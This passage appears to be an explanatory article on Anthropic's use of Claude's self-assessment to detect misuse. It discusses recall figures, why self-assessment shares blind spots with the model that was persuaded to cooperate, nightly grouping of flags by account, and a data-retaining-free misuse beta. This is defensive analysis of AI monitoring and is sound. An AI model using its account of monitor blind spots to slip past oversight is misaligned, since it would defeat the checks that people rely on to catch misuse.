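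Anthropic also removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data. Claude still detected most conversations involving them, with recall of roughly 80% to 90% or more for fraud. A classifier with a fixed list of categories would have difficulty doing this. Claude could presumably already recognise fraud, and the training mainly taught it how to report it.

### What can a model miss in its own conversation?

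The 78% is measured against the judgments of another model, which also makes mistakes. Some press coverage wrongly describes the figure as the share of all harmful conversations that Claude catches.

Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier correctly flags 800 of them. Self-assessment catches 78% of those, or 624. Its true recall could be anywhere from 62.4%, if it catches none of the other 200, to 82.4%, if it catches all of them. The published figure is the same in either case. Any of the 200 that self-assessment does catch would count as false positives in the comparison.

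Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that, in live use, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped improve Anthropic's other classifiers. In August, it identified more than 100,000 cases related to child sexual abuse that were connected to a single customer, and Anthropic reported them to the authorities. In September, it led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. These findings show that self-assessment adds to the other methods, but not how much misuse it misses.

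The main objection to self-assessment, which O'Shei (2026) sets out in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, is that it relies on the same model with the same conversation in its context. A small moderation model may be unable to understand a complicated conversation, but it is separate from whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate. If Claude answered a dangerous chemistry question because it wrongly believed the substance was harmless, it will probably judge the conversation harmless too. Having a model judge itself in training has the same weakness.

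Asking Claude to assess its response can still help. While answering, Claude is trying to be useful and has only the conversation so far. When assessing, it answers a different question, has the complete response, and draws on training specific to that task. The assessment should work best when Claude knew enough to recognise the harm but gave it too little weight, and worst when it didn't know enough.

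Human reviewers could estimate what both models miss by reading conversations that neither flagged, but if 200 harmful conversations remained among nearly a million, they would have to read about 5,000 to find one. A more practical test would use conversations that experts had already labelled, including some that require knowledge Claude lacks.

O'Shei expects companies to keep using both the model's own assessment, for subtle misuse, and fixed controls that don't depend on the model's judgement.

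### Looking across conversations

A false-positive rate of 1% produces too many false alarms for automatic blocking or for people to read every flagged conversation. Anthropic therefore groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious flags in one day to its safety team.

Grouping flags by account removes most random errors. If an account has 20 harmless conversations in a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of three or more flags is about one in 1,000. An account with 20 harmful conversations would get about 16 flags at a recall of 78%. But false flags often aren't independent, just as errors in the two stages of a cascade often aren't. A hospital's poison unit or a security company may trigger the same mistake all day, and grouping would then move its account to the top of the list.

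Offline review also requires someone to keep the conversations, which many businesses don't want Anthropic to do. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which is meant to detect misuse without retaining customers' data (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). The system looks for patterns across many requests and creates a report, called a Safety Case, when it finds a risk (Abdullahi, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). The conversations stay in storage the customer controls. The customer's security team reads the flagged ones and reports back to Anthropic, which receives only data about the alerts.

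This suits a bank that wants to know whether an employee or a compromised agent is misusing Claude. It offers less protection if the customer itself is responsible, because the people reviewing the evidence then have a reason not to report it.
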